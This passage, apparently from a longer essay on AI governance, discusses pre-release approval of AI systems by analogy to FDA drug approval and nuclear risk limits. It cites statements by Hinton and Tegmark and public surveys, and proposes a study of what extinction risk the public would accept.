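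Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that in October Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, said companies should have to prove to a federal regulator that their products are safe. Drug companies do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA, he said, and something similar was "the very least we should have for AI". In an interview published on 3 November, he went further and called for an international authority, which does not currently exist. According to Libnanews, companies would have to give it evidence comparing the expected benefits with the possible damage before release.

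The two requests could lead to opposite decisions. Financial Express' *Same as pharma* reports Hinton's personal estimate that the chance of human extinction from AI within a few decades is 10 to 20 per cent. The lower figure, spread evenly over 30 years, is about 1 in 285 a year. That is 35 times the British limit for a member of the public near a nuclear plant, so a regulator applying that limit would have to refuse approval if the danger came from a single product. A regulator that weighed benefits against harms and accepted Bostrom's figure for the benefits would easily approve the product. Asking companies to show that benefits exceed harms is no stricter than asking them to show safety unless the regulator also demands evidence of the benefits, as the FDA does.

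Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, avoided this problem by asking for both a sliding scale and a fixed ceiling. In evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, he said that companies should show independent, government-appointed experts that benefits outweigh harms. He also listed products that nobody should be able to sell, such as systems that could teach terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrow a government. He would start with rules to protect children, because American voters of both parties support them, and add national security rules later. That order makes political sense, but it delays action on the largest risks.

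Javorsky, who also wants approval before release, admits the FDA's method has drawbacks. Like Chilson, she thinks officials have too little reason to take risks, and she notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She therefore thinks society needs to discuss where to set its "collective risk threshold".

### What the public would accept

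An AI equivalent of medicine's patient-preference studies would have to survey the public, since the public would bear the risk. Existing surveys mostly cover other topics.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It reported that 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either until it was proven safe and controllable or at all. Only 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible. The question gave no way to tell whether respondents who chose "proven safe" had in mind a risk of zero or, for example, 1 in 1,000.

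In a July 2026 survey of Americans by University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers, 49.5 per cent of respondents disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 35.6 per cent agreed that, given those benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. Many people evidently think benefits should count for something. But "AI" in these statements could mean anything from a spelling checker to a superintelligence, so the answers don't show what people would allow for the most dangerous systems.

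Other surveys measure how dangerous people think AI is. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 about the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years, and about whether the government should regulate AI the way the FDA regulates drugs. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents to mark the likelihood of extinction in the next decade or two on a slider from 0 to 100 per cent, and then to rate its impact. The slider started at zero, which may have pulled some answers down. The survey also asked whether companies, national governments or international bodies should manage most of the risks. Neither survey would distinguish between two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent if one found that risk worth taking and the other found it appalling.

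A web page called *Should we build ASI* is worded much more like a patient survey. It asks visitors to vote on whether to build superintelligence, given a 90 per cent chance of a utopia in which everyone is rich and can live as long as they like, and a 10 per cent chance that it kills everyone. The vote can't represent the public, because people choose whether to visit the page. It also offers only one pair of odds, so a "no" could come from someone who would accept a 9 per cent risk or someone who would accept no risk at all.

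A proper study could give a representative sample a series of choices, as the multiple sclerosis and obesity surveys did, varying the probability of disaster, the size of the benefit, who receives it and how soon. Researchers could then estimate the largest risk that respondents would accept for, say, a cure for most cancers ten years earlier. Including people who have cancer would show whether those in greatest need accept more risk to everyone else as well as to themselves. Respondents would have trouble judging benefits that nobody has seen. They would also have trouble with very small probabilities, so the researchers would need to check whether people answered differently when the risk was 1 in 10,000 than when it was 1 in a million.

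Even a very good study couldn't do everything that patient surveys do in medicine. After the FDA approves a drug that most patients would accept, the others can refuse it. If a regulator set the AI ceiling at the risk the median respondent accepted, about half the public would face more risk than they would accept and couldn't opt out. A survey of Americans also wouldn't show what people in other countries would accept. As with drugs, the developer would still have to show that the benefit is real.

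The results would be more useful for choosing a ceiling than for approving a particular model. When American nuclear regulators set their safety goals in the 1980s, they consulted the public and decided that the risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of nearby residents' risk of dying in other accidents. Accidents kill about 200,000 Americans a year, or roughly 1 in 1,700, so the equivalent limit for AI would be about 1 in 1.7 million a year. Researchers could ask people whether AI companies should meet that standard, a stricter one or a looser one, and what benefit, if any, would change their answer.
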